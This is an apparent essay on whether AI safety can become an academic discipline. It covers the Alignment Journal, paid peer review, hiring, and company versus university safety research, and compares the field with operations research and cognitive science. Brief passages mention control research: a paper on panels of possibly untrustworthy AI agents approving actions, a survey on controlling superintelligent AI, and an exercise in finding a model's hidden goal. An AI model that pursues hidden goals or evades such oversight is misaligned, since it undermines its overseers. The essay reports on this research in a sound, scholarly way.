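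Riedel and MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026. They run its operations, while eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions and hear appeals. According to the journal's account of its staff and scope, the editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at MIT; Benjamin Van Roy, an engineering professor at Stanford who also leads a team at Google DeepMind; Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London; Daniel Murfet, who taught mathematics at the University of Melbourne before moving to Timaeus, an alignment research organisation; and the philosopher Seth Lazar. Seven advisers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, give strategic advice but do not normally handle papers.

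These editors could help the journal pass the tenure test. A mathematics department judging an article in the journal can ask Murfet or Tsimerman, whose mathematics its professors may already know. Futures studies also relied at first on the standing of Margaret Mead and others, and it lost that support when they were gone, but an editorial board can at least recruit successors.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed, and NTT Research, Riedel's employer, provides in-kind support. The managing editors expect the journal to become an independent nonprofit. Distill, an online machine-learning journal that published well-known work on interpretability, is a discouraging precedent. It opened in 2017 and stopped in 2021, when its volunteer editors were worn out. Distill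 was famous for its interactive diagrams, which took a lot of work to make, and the new journal does not plan to have any.

*The Alignment Journal* at first accepted submissions only by invitation. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could submit. Its homepage that day showed no published papers and four under review, two of which did not yet have reviewers.

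One of the four papers is about when a panel of AI agents can safely approve another agent's actions, even if every member might be untrustworthy. Each member reports whether a proposed action is better for its own goals than a safe default, and the action goes ahead if no more than a set number object. The paper proves exactly when this rule leaves the person in charge at least as well off on average. Another paper extends a theorem that any sufficiently capable general agent must contain a model of its world. A third models how an imperfect measure of human values can lead to disaster, and the fourth critically surveys methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

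### Paying and naming reviewers

Most journals give reviewers no pay or public credit, and many reviewers are slow or careless. Riedel and MacKinlay suggested paying $100 plus $20 a page, doubling the sum for an excellent review, and adding $100 for each week the review is early. A reviewer who wrote an ordinary review of a twenty-page paper in three weeks, with four allowed, would earn $600. They expected to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, which is small compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimate a typical American paper costs to produce.

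They had already tried paying reviewers on a smaller scale for the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference, ODYSSEY, at a cost of about $850 a paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors afterwards. The conference's deadline could explain both, so the trial is weak evidence of whether payment made reviewers faster.

Paying reviewers may put off some outsiders. The managing editors worry that other academics will see it as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, and that editors will favour their friends. Some good reviewers, such as staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and foreign students on American visas, can't accept payment, though they may be able to send the money to a charity instead.

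Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper. Under the April plan, if the editors accept it, they publish the reviewers' names by default. One reviewer also writes an abstract for readers, which the journal now calls a review summary. Authors need not agree with the summary, and they may withdraw the paper if they can't persuade the reviewer or the editors to change it.

The summaries from ODYSSEY are frank, and a hiring committee could learn much more from them than from a journal's name. Rif Saurous, reviewing a mathematical model of how general abilities emerge as AI models grow, wrote that nothing in the model learns, and that the paper doesn't explain why general abilities appear suddenly above a certain size. Daniel Herrmann explained why one paper's definition of a fair decision problem could be valuable to decision theorists, but warned that readers hoping for new mathematics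 "may find the proofs anticlimactic".

Busy committees may still want a grade, but the instructions for the ODYSSEY summaries told reviewers not to give one. The April plan therefore includes awards, such as one for the paper of the year. Riedel and MacKinlay admit that editors would then hand out most of the prestige, through a process less transparent to authors and harder to appeal than ordinary review.

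### Why a journal and not a conference

Most machine-learning researchers publish at conferences. Riedel and MacKinlay chose a journal so that they can publish papers as soon as they are ready and also use reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. Conferences mostly draw reviewers from the people who submit papers. They also think that conference reviewers are often rushed and that conferences value short-term gains in AI capabilities over understanding.

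Publishing in a journal with no track record is a risk for young authors. A doctoral student with one good theorem could instead send it to a machine-learning conference that every computer science department knows. The student can't publish the same work in both, although the journal's editors will consider a much-expanded version of a conference paper. Established professors can take the risk, but a journal meant to help people get jobs will need articles from people who are looking for jobs.

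Mathematicians and philosophers have less to lose by publishing in a journal, because their departments are used to judging journal articles and rarely know how much a machine-learning conference paper should count. The journal may therefore become useful to them first.

### What the editors decline

A paper has to be correct, give insight into intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing some alignment researchers could read at the moment. Its main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted. A theorem passes easily. A proof that some approach can't work could also pass, because the editors would like more negative results. A finding that one company's latest model flatters its users would probably fail.

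The editors also list common kinds of paper that they decline without review.

| Kind of paper | What they decline | What could bring it into scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | A report of what researchers found in a model | A formal claim about what such findings can establish |
| Evaluations of what models can or tend to do | Results alone | A theoretical or conceptual advance |
| Attacks and defences | Results that ignore theory | Serious use of theory |
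| Training methods | Techniques that rest mainly on good performance | A principled account of the method |
| Benchmarks and datasets | All | No exception given |
| Surveys | A summary of the literature | Deep synthesis |
| Position essays | An agenda or opinion | A strong technical or conceptual contribution |

They are also unlikely for now to review work on AI governance, ethics, security engineering or how people interact with AI. Nearly half of the people in the field's 2025 headcount worked on policy, governance or advocacy, so the journal currently offers them little. Much recent conference work on interpretability and resisting malicious prompts would also fall outside its scope.

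The managing editors are starting narrow partly because researchers complained to them that theory was badly served, while conferences already publish plenty of experimental work. Riedel also told commenters that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. Riedel thought publishing in areas with less objective standards was risky because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning".

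Hambrick and Chen describe this conflict between being different from the established disciplines and earning their respect. Riedel's answer is to earn respect first, with work that a sceptical mathematician can check.

A commenter on the first announcement objected that the key questions about alignment are philosophical, and wanted room for speculative work that might not be clear even to its author but made some progress on what matters. Riedel replied that separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical papers might help but would be hard to get right in a new journal. Lazar has since joined the board, and the editors now welcome moral philosophy that bears on alignment. But they want conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", which still excludes most of what the commenter had in mind.

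Another commenter thought "theoretical AI safety" would be a more accurate name for the journal, since some of the commenter's own research is about which AI systems would be harmless even if they did not share human values. Others objected to the tone of the announcement, which promised that taking part would be "credibly status-accruing". They thought professors outside the online alignment community would feel it wasn't addressed to them. This matters because those professors will decide whether to count the journal's articles. Riedel agreed to use more conventional language.

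The editors have also decided not to publish replications at first, although they welcome refutations of published results. It is a pity to exclude replications, since none of the ten alignment papers that Navaie examined cited an independent one.

The narrow focus on alignment theory seems right for a new journal. If it competed with the large conferences for experimental papers, it would mostly get papers they had rejected. But a journal can influence only people who want to publish in it, and someone who tests models for dangerous abilities or drafts AI laws has little reason to care what its reviewers think. The journal could set the standard for alignment theory while conferences, companies and funders still judge the rest of AI safety.

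### When publication no longer shows skill

A published paper has long been evidence that its author is a capable researcher, because writing a good one was difficult. AI weakens this evidence even when the paper is correct. Suppose half of the applicants for a job are strong researchers, and that 50 percent of the strong applicants and 10 percent of the others have a paper at a leading conference. A committee that picks at random among the applicants with such a paper will get a strong researcher 83 percent of the time. If AI raises those shares to 95 percent of the strong applicants and 85 percent of the others, the committee will get a strong researcher 53 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent it would get by picking at random from all applicants.

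In the Alignment Journal's plans for adapting to AI, Riedel and MacKinlay mention an extreme case, a new journal called Mirror that publishes interpretability research language models carry out and write up. If a job applicant put their own name on such a paper, a committee that only read the paper would have little way of knowing that a model had done the work.

The managing editors still intend to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, since bans are hard to enforce. They are building a tool to check papers for significant errors before review. They expect to treat obviously machine-written text as a reason to look more closely at a paper, but not as grounds for rejection.

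AI can also do part of the reviewing. At AAAI's 2026 conference, all 22,977 papers in full review received a clearly labelled AI review, costing less than a dollar each. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the largest advantages in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important, and only 13.8 percent of reviewers said that one had changed their evaluation. Newer models may judge importance better. For now, AI can do much of the checking, but people still decide which problems matter, and a field's reviewers get most of their influence from that decision.

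Journals are still useful because readers need to know which papers are sound and worth their time. Review summaries could help with this however a paper was written. A signed summary might also become some evidence of the reviewer's own judgement, although reviewers can use AI too. But a committee can't learn from a summary how much of the paper the author could have done alone.

Hiring committees may therefore come to rely less on journals and more on questioning candidates in person. This suits a subject with its own departments. For example, a computer science department has plenty of professors who can tell whether a candidate understands a proof about algorithms. Few departments have anyone who could do the same for a proof about panels of untrustworthy AI agents, so the committee may ask about ordinary computer science instead.

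## Practitioners and academics

Hiring committees matter only to people who want academic posts. Practitioners, who apply a field's knowledge in companies, governments or consultancies, have to satisfy a manager or a client. Managers and clients usually want different things than hiring committees do.

Suppose an airline asks one of its analysts how many spare crews to keep at each airport next winter. It needs the answer before it draws up the rosters, and a roughly right answer will save most of the money that an exact one would. If the analyst's method works well, the airline has good reason to keep it from other airlines. A professor who studies the same problem wins promotion by showing something about crew scheduling in general, even if that takes three years, and has to publish it so that other specialists can check and cite it.

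Jobs outside academia can help a field grow, because students enrol in subjects that lead to work. The foresight degree at Houston survives because people want its skills for their jobs. But employers can also hire away the teachers, as they did in computer science in the 1970s, and those who leave may never publish what they learn afterwards. Futures studies and operations research both got the balance between practice and academic work wrong, in opposite directions.

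### Futurists as consultants

Research on the future attracted leading social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s, including Kenneth Boulding and Daniel Bell. The historian Jenny Andersson writes that in the 1980s and 1990s the field moved out of the established social sciences, partly into newer areas such as risk studies, and that futurists found customers in a booming market for paid advice. Most of the futurists she interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made forecasts for governments and companies. Others ran scenario exercises and Delphi panels on how to govern the world, or workshops for UNESCO.

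This market gave futurists a living when universities offered hardly any posts. But a consultant's report belongs to the client, and other futurists can't check a forecast they never see. Andersson calls the expertise behind such predictions opaque and asks how anyone could hold forecasters to account.

Clients don't always need a forecast to be right, either. Andersson discusses Nathaniel Rich's novel *Odds Against Tomorrow*, in which companies hire futurists so that they can show a court they tried to foresee disasters, a purpose that a wrong forecast serves as well as a right one. The novel exaggerates, but a futurist whose income depends on clients like these has little reason to spend years improving the method.

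### How operations research won departments

Operations research uses scientific and mathematical methods to improve how organisations run. It began in Britain in the late 1930s, as the country prepared for war with Germany. Scientists from many disciplines worked on whatever problems military officers had. One group studied the convoys that carried supplies across the Atlantic. Doubling the number of ships in a convoy doubles the area it covers but lengthens its edge by only about 41 percent, so each escort ship can protect more cargo. The navy switched to larger convoys.

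After the war the analysts moved into industry. In the early 1950s Russell Ackoff and the philosopher C. West Churchman started one of the first degree programmes in operations research, at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland. Other universities followed, and the subject gained departments, doctorates and journals. According to Ackoff's *Where do You Intend to Go Now?* (1986), almost every major American and European corporation had its own operations research group by the early 1960s.

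### Ackoff's attack

In 1978 Ackoff told the British Operational Research Society that operational research had no future unless it changed. He published the first of his two lectures as *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979). He blamed academic operations research and the professional societies, and admitted that he had helped to start both.

The blog post *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (McGee's Musings, 2003) reproduces the core of the argument. By the mid-1960s, most people who taught operations research in American universities had never practised it. They had learned it from textbooks, which consist mainly of techniques, and they taught those techniques to their students. Operations researchers had let problems determine their work for the first two decades, but afterwards they chose problems to fit their techniques.

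Ackoff's 1986 essay illustrates this with a man who walks round his house with a screwdriver, looking for loose screws. A neighbour persuades him to look for whatever needs mending and then fetch the right tool. He returns from his workshop with the screwdriver and a file, finds a loose nail, files a slot in its head and screws it in.

Managers' problems had meanwhile changed. Just after the war, companies could sell nearly everything they made, so they wanted to know how to make it cheaply, and mathematics was well suited to that. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 lamps a year, pays $50 each time it places an order, and spends $4 a year to store one lamp. The cheapest order size is the square root of 2 × 1,000 × 50 ÷ 4, or about 158 lamps. The formula takes the 1,000 sales as given, but by the 1960s industry could make more than people were buying, and managers most wanted to know how to get customers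 to buy. Later they wanted to know which new products to develop or which companies to buy. Ackoff called such tangles of connected problems "messes" and thought no set of equations could capture them.

Operations researchers mostly kept to the problems they could solve, and more junior managers became responsible for those problems. Engineers and business graduates learned the same techniques, so companies had less need for specialists. By the late 1970s, Ackoff says, almost all corporate operations research groups had moved to lower levels of their companies or closed. By the 1980s the professional journals contained almost no discussion of real problems.

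In the second lecture, he proposed that analysts help organisations plan the future they wanted, together with the people affected. As early as 1972 he had compared the profession's meetings to wakes, according to his obituary by INFORMS (2009), the main American society for the subject. He broke with operations research altogether in the 1970s, according to a biography by INFORMS. Though a founder of the academic subject, he ended his career as a practitioner, setting up a consulting institute after he retired from the Wharton School in 1986.

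### The replies to Ackoff

Several of Ackoff's colleagues agreed that something was wrong. *The Last Mohicans of OR*, an article in *Interfaces*, called his challenge one of the most serious the subject faced. The journal's readers had been arguing fiercely about whether queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, was any use, and the article treated this quarrel as a symptom of a deeper problem. *Changing the Future of Operations Research*, also published in 1979, warned separately that other fields might take the subject over.

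The most constructive response came from Britain. *Reaching the Problems that Traditional OR/MS Methods Cannot Reach* (Mingers, 2008) describes soft operations research, a family of methods for situations where people don't agree on what the problem is. One example is the risks at London's Notting Hill Carnival, which involve the police, residents, shop owners, the council and a West Indian community that is itself divided. These groups want different things, so no one can calculate the best way to run the carnival. In Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology, analysts first learn as much as they can about the history and politics of a situation. They then model the activity as each party sees it, use the models to structure a debate, and look for changes that all the parties can live with.

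Mingers reports that academics and practitioners accepted these methods nearly everywhere except in the United States, where the leading journals and master's degrees ignored them. This partly supports Ackoff, because American reviewers decided what counted as good operations research and kept out the sort of work he thought managers needed. The control over reputation that protects a discipline from outsiders can also preserve its bad habits.

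Ackoff's explanation of why companies lost interest is less certain. *Paradigm Change in Operations Research* traces the British profession's crisis of confidence partly to the end of the long postwar boom, when companies shrank or abolished their analysts' groups. A company that needs to save money may close such a group regardless of what academics publish. Britain also offers a rough test of Ackoff's explanation, because most British master's courses worked closely with practitioners and included projects inside organisations, according to Pidd (2001) in *The futures of OR*. If remote teaching had been the main cause of the closures, British groups should have done better. Many of them closed too, and in later decades this was mostly because of privatisation and competition.

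Twenty years later, Pidd, who was president of the Operational Research Society, agreed with Ackoff that messy strategic problems needed new methods. But he thought Ackoff was wrong to imply that heavy mathematics had little to offer strategy, since large optimisation models were by then setting prices. Pidd's students at Lancaster had found work in nearly every part of the British economy, but their jobs were seldom called operations research. They became business analysts, credit analysts or consultants. His society had about 3,000 members and INFORMS about 10,000, and neither had grown much in twenty years.

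The subject survived in universities, although Ackoff had predicted it would die. Employers kept hiring its graduates, which gave students a reason to enrol and departments a reason to exist, even when professors had little to do with those employers. Demand for teaching can keep a discipline alive after its research has lost touch with practice, which is partly why professors can ignore a critic like Ackoff.

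### How many AI safety researchers work for AI companies

AI safety so far resembles futures studies more than operations research, since it has many jobs outside universities and few university posts of its own. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 people in the field, 620 of them technical safety researchers. About one in seven of those researchers, 90 in all, work at four companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The largest technical group listed, with 50 people, was at the British government's AI Security Institute.

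The company figures are probably too low. The compiler said he had worked partly from the companies' published research agendas and that the final numbers were intuitive guesses. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. If the true company figures were twice as high and the other figures were right, about a quarter of technical researchers would work for these four companies.

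Safety researchers are also a small minority inside the companies. The count lists 25 people at OpenAI, including those who work on policy, out of around 3,000 employees. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Technical safety staff across the field grew by about 21 percent a year, while a reader of the count estimated that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent.

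Company safety researchers are partly practitioners and partly academics, because they publish papers that university researchers read and cite. But much of what they know doesn't suit a paper. MATS Research, which runs the Berkeley fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It distinguishes safety research at the leading companies from the job of putting the results into a product. An engineer in that job has to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS concluded that no one can study this work outside the companies. It also found that employers trust an endorsement from a colleague they know more than publications, so a researcher who plans to stay in industry has less reason to publish.

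### Pay, computing power and joint posts

*AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. Over the period studied, annual income rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million for the top 1 percent in companies and from $301,000 to $392,000 for the top 1 percent in universities. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones, and about 70 percent of those who moved were still in a company five years later. These figures cover all AI researchers, and safety researchers may earn less.

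The same article gives Stanford University's figures for where people go after a doctorate in AI. In 2011, about 41 percent went to companies and 42 percent stayed in academia, compared with 71 and 20 percent in 2022. A fifth is still enough to fill academic posts, since most professors train far more doctoral students than are needed to replace them. Universities lose more when an established professor leaves than when a new graduate does, because they may also lose the professor's courses, open research and future doctoral students.

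Companies attract academics with resources as well as pay. When Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that safety research on the most advanced models requires. Academic laboratories working alone built about 65 percent of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s, but that share fell below 10 percent in the 2020s.

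Joint posts seem to offer a way round this. Professors can keep their university jobs while they work for a company, as Benjamin Van Roy does at Stanford and Google DeepMind, or take leave and come back. Doctoral students then learn from someone who has worked with the strongest models. But 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarises a July 2026 report by The Information that gives reason to doubt that professors on leave will return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who went to AI companies on academic leave to stay there. He said it would be very hard to go back to supervising students with little equipment after using a company's resources. Two of the professors who joined Meta that month, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois, are known for research on making AI trustworthy, and it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching.

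AI companies are recruiting beyond computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after he won the Fields Medal. Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economists since May to study AI's effect on jobs, and some observers worried that company backing would distort their research. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) raises the concern that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Governments will find it harder to get independent advice on an AI company's safety claims if most of the people who could judge those claims work for that company or one of its rivals.

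### The safety teams at OpenAI

A company can also reorganise its researchers much faster than a university can. OpenAI has set up several teams to work on the risks of advanced AI and disbanded at least three.

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | To find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | To advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AI that can do most human work | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024 |
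| Mission Alignment | To promote the company's aim that such AI should benefit everyone | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | To judge whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe | Disbanded at the end of July 2026, according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI said in 2024 that it was integrating the Superalignment group more deeply into its other research. Jan Leike, who co-led the group, wrote when he resigned that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left OpenAI because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish.

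Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, would become OpenAI's "chief futurist". In July, OpenAI put safety under its research division, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. By August, Achiam had left the company.

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about words. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said its research leaders for these subjects all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic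 model risks* (2026) reports both accounts and makes a fair case for the change, which is that a central safety team can end up collecting warnings without acting on them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may get problems fixed sooner. Early in August, after the reported change, OpenAI slowed the release of a model because its hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company called critical.

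Whatever the change did for safety at OpenAI, teams this short-lived are a poor place to build up a field. Superalignment lasted ten months, Mission Alignment less than a year and a half, and Preparedness under three years by the longest count. All three were shorter than a typical American doctorate. OpenAI may be an extreme case, though, since Anthropic has had researchers working on interpretability since its founding in 2021.

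### Inside the companies or outside

The case for doing safety research inside the companies rests mainly on access. In Anthropic's exercise, where teams tried to find a model's hidden goal, the only team that failed was the one limited to talking to the model. Outsiders can usually only talk to a company's best models, and before release they may not be able to do even that. METR, a nonprofit, and Britain's AI Security Institute do test some models early, but by agreement with the companies. METR tested OpenAI's o3 in the weeks before its release in April 2025 and reported that it had little time. Researchers inside a company also have a chance of getting a release delayed.

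Bengio (2026) urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, in an open letter in the newsletter Transformer. He admitted that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he thinks company researchers are in the same position. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does safety research, so he is not neutral, but his point about motives doesn't depend on his neutrality.

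Interviews that New York Magazine published in October 2026 with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind partly support him. According to 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the interviews, they knew about the dangers when they joined but later lost trust in their employers. Some said managers listened carefully, promised changes and then did nothing. The interviews don't show what those who stayed think. The eight also had different reasons for leaving. Some feared losing control of the technology, others objected to military work, and some thought research on unemployment would be better done elsewhere.

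The companies' limits on what people can say may matter more than people's motives. Until May 2024, OpenAI could make departing staff choose between keeping their shares and being free to criticise the company. It dropped the condition after journalists exposed it. A researcher who finds an embarrassing flaw in an unreleased model needs the company's permission to publish it, and outsiders can't repeat the study without access to the model.

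The two sides are partly talking about different research. Proofs about when one agent can trust another need no model, and researchers can develop many interpretability methods on models that anyone can download. Universities can do this work as well as companies can, apart from the cost of computing. Research on how a particular unreleased model behaves, and on the engineering that makes a product safe, needs access that only its maker can give. Outsiders can get that access without becoming employees if companies grant it or a government requires them to. This seems better for checking companies' claims, because the checkers' salaries then don't depend on what they find.

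Ackoff thought that professionals should go wherever the people they serve take them. This is good advice for an analyst helping a shop, but a safety researcher at an AI company serves the public as well as an employer, and the two may want different answers. Ackoff also thought that a company exists to serve everyone with a stake in it, which suggests that safety researchers should work closely with AI companies but answer to someone else.

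Students on British operations research courses did projects inside real organisations and then returned to the university to be examined. Doctoral students in AI safety could spend six months at a company or a government institute on the same terms. They would need an agreement on publication before they started, because a thesis whose main result stays secret won't help them get an academic job.

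## Absorption by a larger discipline

Most of the professors examining an AI safety thesis would be computer scientists. They already supervise most of the field's doctoral students and review many of its papers, so AI safety could become a branch of computer science without anyone deciding that it should.

When a larger discipline absorbs a field, the field loses its separate identity, but its questions may survive. Political scientists who work on deterrence still ask what stops one nuclear state from attacking another, as the strategists of the 1950s did. In other cases, scholars in the larger discipline keep the topic but replace the question with one that their colleagues reward. For example, a finance professor who studies the social duties of companies will probably ask whether responsible companies make more money.

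Absorption can also be partial. Most scholars of international business still call themselves that but answer to colleagues in finance or marketing. Researchers in other fields took only the parts of cybernetics they wanted.

### What became of cognitive science

Cognitive scientists study how minds work, and they founded the field on the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. A 1978 report to the Sloan Foundation named six disciplines that contributed to it: psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology. In 1979, two psychologists and an AI researcher incorporated the Cognitive Science Society, whose journal, *Cognitive Science*, had started two years earlier. The early planners expected the first departments to hire people from all six disciplines and later ones to hire people trained in cognitive science itself. Computer science had grown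 in much the same way.

Forty years later, *What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) used four indicators to check whether cognitive science had done the same.

| Indicator | What they examined | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors' departments | 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* since 2000 | Mostly psychology, with under 10 percent from cognitive science departments and almost no anthropology |
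| Citations | The journals linked to *Cognitive Science* by citation in 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Too many in psychology, few in neuroscience, none in anthropology or philosophy |
| Professors' doctorates | Staff of the departments that award doctorates in cognitive science | Mostly in the founding disciplines, unevenly spread, with none in anthropology |
| Undergraduate courses | 33 bachelor's degrees in North America | No agreed curriculum |

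For the citation indicator, they used hierarchical clustering. A program joins the two journals with the most similar citations, then the next most similar pair or group, and continues until every journal is on one tree. Journals that join early have similar citations. They concluded that psychology had essentially absorbed the field, at least judging by the field's flagship journal.

The two university indicators are closer to Hambrick and Chen's proposed test for a discipline. Only a handful of departments have ever awarded doctorates in cognitive science, and most of their professors trained in something else, whereas a mathematics professor normally has a doctorate in mathematics. Students of cognitive science don't share much training either. Only 8 of the 33 degrees required more than half of the coursework to be explicitly about cognitive science, and 7 required no such course. No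 subject, not even psychology, was a core requirement at more than 80 percent of the colleges.

Núñez and colleagues explained the failure with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A successful research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a belt of lesser assumptions that they adjust when results go against them. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, looked for an unseen planet and found Neptune. Cognitive scientists had not protected their core. Some came to deny that the mind works through symbols, and others came to deny that thinking happens only in the head. Even the word "cognitive" came to mean different things, since cognitive linguists define themselves against Noam Chomsky, whose theory of language had helped to found the field.

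On this account, psychologists came to dominate cognitive science without setting out to, because they stayed while scholars in the other disciplines gradually lost interest in treating the mind as a computer. The field's founders may have made this likely by defining it through one theory of the mind that suited some of the six disciplines much better than others.

### Replies from cognitive scientists

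The society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, published eleven commentaries on the audit. In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, Schunn (2019) criticized the clustering. The tree puts each journal on a single branch, even one that draws equally on psychology, linguistics and computer science. Psychology is also much larger than its partner disciplines, and many of the journal's authors trained in it and will cite the work they know. Both problems would push *Cognitive Science* towards psychology on the tree even if the field were healthy. Yet between 2000 and 2014, the main cognitive science journals formed a tighter group and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology.

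This is a good objection to one indicator, but it doesn't address the professors' doctorates or the curricula. On those, Schunn argues that a department that tries to cover six disciplines will do all of them badly, so each specialises. Rensselaer has more psychologists, for example, and Johns Hopkins more linguists. He also points out that identical departments would make the field vulnerable, just as planting a single crop leaves a region vulnerable to one blight. If all of them relied on neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would hurt every one.

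Specialising may be sensible for each department, but it makes it harder for graduates to get jobs in the others. A new PhD from a department full of linguists isn't an obvious candidate for one full of psychologists, and may do better applying to linguistics departments. Stephen Turner thought an internal labour market was essential to a discipline, and one can't easily form when the few departments want such different people.

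Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, accepted that the figures on training were discouraging but thought the audit had covered the wrong journal. She examined ten years of *Topics in Cognitive Science* and found that 55 of 442 contributions to its themed collections (12 percent) dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. Citation counts would miss much of this influence. Her example was an article on how people in rural Madagascar think about death. More than half of its 51 sources were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals, because anthropologists often publish in books.

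However, the two journals choose their articles differently, as Bender notes. The editors of *Cognitive Science* mostly choose from what researchers submit, while the editors of *Topics* look for neglected subjects. Her figures are therefore better evidence that editors can keep a small discipline involved than that it would stay involved without their efforts.

Others rejected the test. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, wrote that the test's criteria didn't reflect the true nature of a field that was thriving in research and education. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* similarly describes cognitive science as alive and well, on a path its founders had not expected. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, put the question to two of the founders. Don Norman replied that he had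 never believed there would be a single coherent view of cognition, and that no discipline has one, while Allan Collins said he hadn't thought about it.

These replies seriously weaken the argument from Lakatos. Schunn notes that psychologists still disagree about why people forget, a question they have studied since 1880, and no one doubts that psychology is a discipline. But the replies do much less to explain why so few universities hire people with doctorates in cognitive science. In their answer to the commentaries, *For the Sciences They Are A-Changin’* (2020), Núñez and his co-authors described cognitive science as a multidisciplinary field, in which several disciplines work side by side, that had never become an interdisciplinary one, in which they combine.

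### How psychology's share grew

Gentner, a psychologist, agreed with the audit on one point, that psychology had become far too dominant. Psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in the first issues of *Cognitive Science* in 1978 and over half of those in early 2008. She once calculated that they would write all of the journal's papers by 2038 if the trend continued.

She identified two habits that strengthen a majority. Reviewers tended to insist that every paper include an experiment on people, so a linguist with a large collection of texts or an AI researcher with a good simulation had to do psychology as well to get published. Reviewers also find it easier to recognise excellent work in their own subject. Suppose that half of a journal's submissions come from psychologists, and that reviewers accept 30 percent of these and 20 percent of the rest. Psychologists will write 60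 percent of the published papers. If each new round of submissions has the same mix as the papers published in the previous round, their share will rise to 69 percent in the second round and 77 percent in the third. A small bias can therefore have a large effect, even if no reviewer wants to exclude anyone.

Psychology's real share seems to have levelled off. Gentner cites Richard Cooper's count of submissions to *Cognitive Science*, in which authors could name more than one discipline. The share naming psychology fell from 78 percent in 2002–2006 to 71 percent in 2015–2019, while the share naming AI and computer science fell from 25 percent to 12 percent. Bender (2022) noted in *Introduction to topiCS Volume 14, Issue 4* that this withdrawal of AI had received much less attention than the displacement of anthropology and philosophy. So cognitive science had lost many of its AI researchers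 by the time language models gave it a new kind of mind to study.

Abburu and Mukherjee's *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (2024) covers a wider set of publications from 2012 to 2022, including the society's conference papers. First authors were in psychology departments for 57 percent of the articles in two cognitive science journals, compared with 59 percent in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. The most common keywords were also nearly the same. The main difference was that cognitive scientists built more computer models. These results address the complaint that the 2019 audit relied too much on one journal.

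### Training cognitive scientists in 2025

In May 2025 the society held an online discussion of how universities teach cognitive science. Lombrozo (2025) wrote in *Challenges and Opportunities for Cognitive Science in Higher Education* that few universities have a cognitive science department and that even those often rely on courses from other departments. She thought the variety in what students learn was worth supporting.

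Goldrick was more worried in *Enhancing CogSci training to strengthen our field*. He argued that training students in one discipline at a time makes the whole field less interdisciplinary. He also gave an example of how little a programme without its own department may have to work with. The programme has half a teaching post of its own, and of the fourteen courses students take for the major, only two required ones and about two options are designed for them. He proposed better courses, starting with introductory ones that make students move between disciplines, such as a course at Franklin & Marshall College that looks at morality through philosophy, psychology, anthropology, neuroscience and AI.

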